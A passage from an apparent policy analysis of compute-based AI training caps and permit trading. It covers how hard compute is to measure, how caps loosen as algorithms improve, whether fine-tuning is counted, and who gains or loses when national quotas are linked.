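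The government would also have to know how much compute the foreign developer used. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures reported by developers. Cloud companies' billing records would help, but each company's records cover only its own service. Meters built into chips might supply the missing figures. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

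Some proposals would put pressure on countries instead of charging for individual models. Belfield suggests barring countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, considers preventing countries outside the treaty from renting chips in member countries or using models there over the internet. These sanctions would be simpler to apply than a charge on every model, but they would also affect organizations with no plans to train anything dangerous, such as hospitals and small firms in the excluded countries.

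### A cap that loosens every year

A training cap fixed in FLOP loosens as algorithms improve, because the same amount of compute can then train a more capable model. A cap on carbon dioxide doesn't loosen in this way, since a tonne emitted in 2030 will warm the planet about as much as one emitted today.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to better selection of training data. The saving in training compute could be well below ninetyfold, because compute also depends on the amount of data, and similar scores on several benchmarks do not make two models equal. A single pair of models is also not enough to estimate a yearly rate.

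The effect of a fixed cap is very sensitive to that rate. Suppose governments issue 100 permits every year:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability | Worth of 100 permits after 1 year, in today's permits | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 150 | 338 | 759 |
| One half | 200 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Two thirds | 300 | 2,700 | 24,300 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves each year, governments must halve the number of permits each year just to keep capabilities where they are. Carbon caps usually fall by only a few percent a year. Saved permits add to the problem, because 100 permits saved for three years would let a developer do as much as 800 permits used today. Compute permits should probably expire quickly, even though letting firms save allowances has made carbon caps cheaper to meet.

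The effect of a quota also depends on which compute the permits cover. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other work after the main training run can improve a model as much as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold would. They recommend counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute. That would be convenient for a reporting rule, but in a permit market it would let developers use one of the best ways to improve a model without buying permits. Developers have since moved much more compute into this later work, so a regulator would now have stronger reasons to count it.

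A carbon price encourages firms to find cleaner methods, which reduce the harm. A price on compute would encourage developers to get more capability from each FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi think American export controls have already had this effect in China, where DeepSeek reached similar performance to frontier models at a fraction of the cost. They welcome the result because it saves energy, but the same innovation would defeat a cap meant to slow AI down.

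Capping experiments as well as final runs might slow the search for better methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would go further by prohibiting research that advances towards superintelligence, but it still warns that new development methods would weaken the agreement. Regulators could instead adjust the cap for efficiency. Heim and Koessler note that compute adjusted in this way, or "effective compute", tracks risk better than FLOP does but is much harder to measure.

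Trade makes this adjustment more important. Suppose developers in B get twice as much capability from a permit as developers in A. If A sells B 4 permits, total compute stays the same, but A gives up 4 units of capability and B gains 8. The net gain benefits developers but also increases whatever risk comes with capability. Linking two markets can therefore loosen a cap even when neither government issues extra permits.

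### Who would gain and lose

Leading American developers would probably want to buy permits from abroad. Under separate quotas, they could trade only with each other, and the number of permits their government issued would limit their largest runs. Linking the quotas would let them buy from countries with fewer uses for permits, unless their government opposed the payments or the sellers' governments blocked the sales. Chinese developers might value extra permits just as highly, but they would face the most resistance from sellers allied with the United States.

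The effect of linking on smaller developers would depend on where they were. If the quotas were separate, a French developer could buy French permits without outbidding OpenAI. Linking would raise the price to whatever the leading developers were willing to pay. If the French developer received permits free, it could sell them at that price, but it would then have money instead of compute and fall further behind the frontier. Small American developers would have to compete with the leaders' bids with or without a link.

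Countries without AI developers have the most to gain from linking if they receive permits. Under separate quotas, such a country could not use its 20 permits. With a link and a price of 45, it could sell them for 900. But these would be surplus permits, like Russia's under Kyoto, and selling them would raise the world's total training compute by 20 units. Governments could prevent this by issuing fewer permits elsewhere, but the leading countries would then bear the cost of 900 and might find it easier to give poorer countries no permits.

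Without permits to sell, those countries would depend on how others spent the revenue. If each government paid a dividend only to its own residents, most of the money would go to people in the countries that already had the chips.

Users can benefit from a model wherever it was trained, so they have less reason than developers to care which country holds the permits. Linked quotas would probably give users better models sooner, because more permits could go into the largest runs. Separate quotas would delay those models, unless a country with a large quota could train them on its own. Users would lose most under a separate quota with strict market-access rules, because their own developers could not train such a model and the rules would keep out a foreign one. They would also be the best protected if the delayed models turned out to be dangerous.
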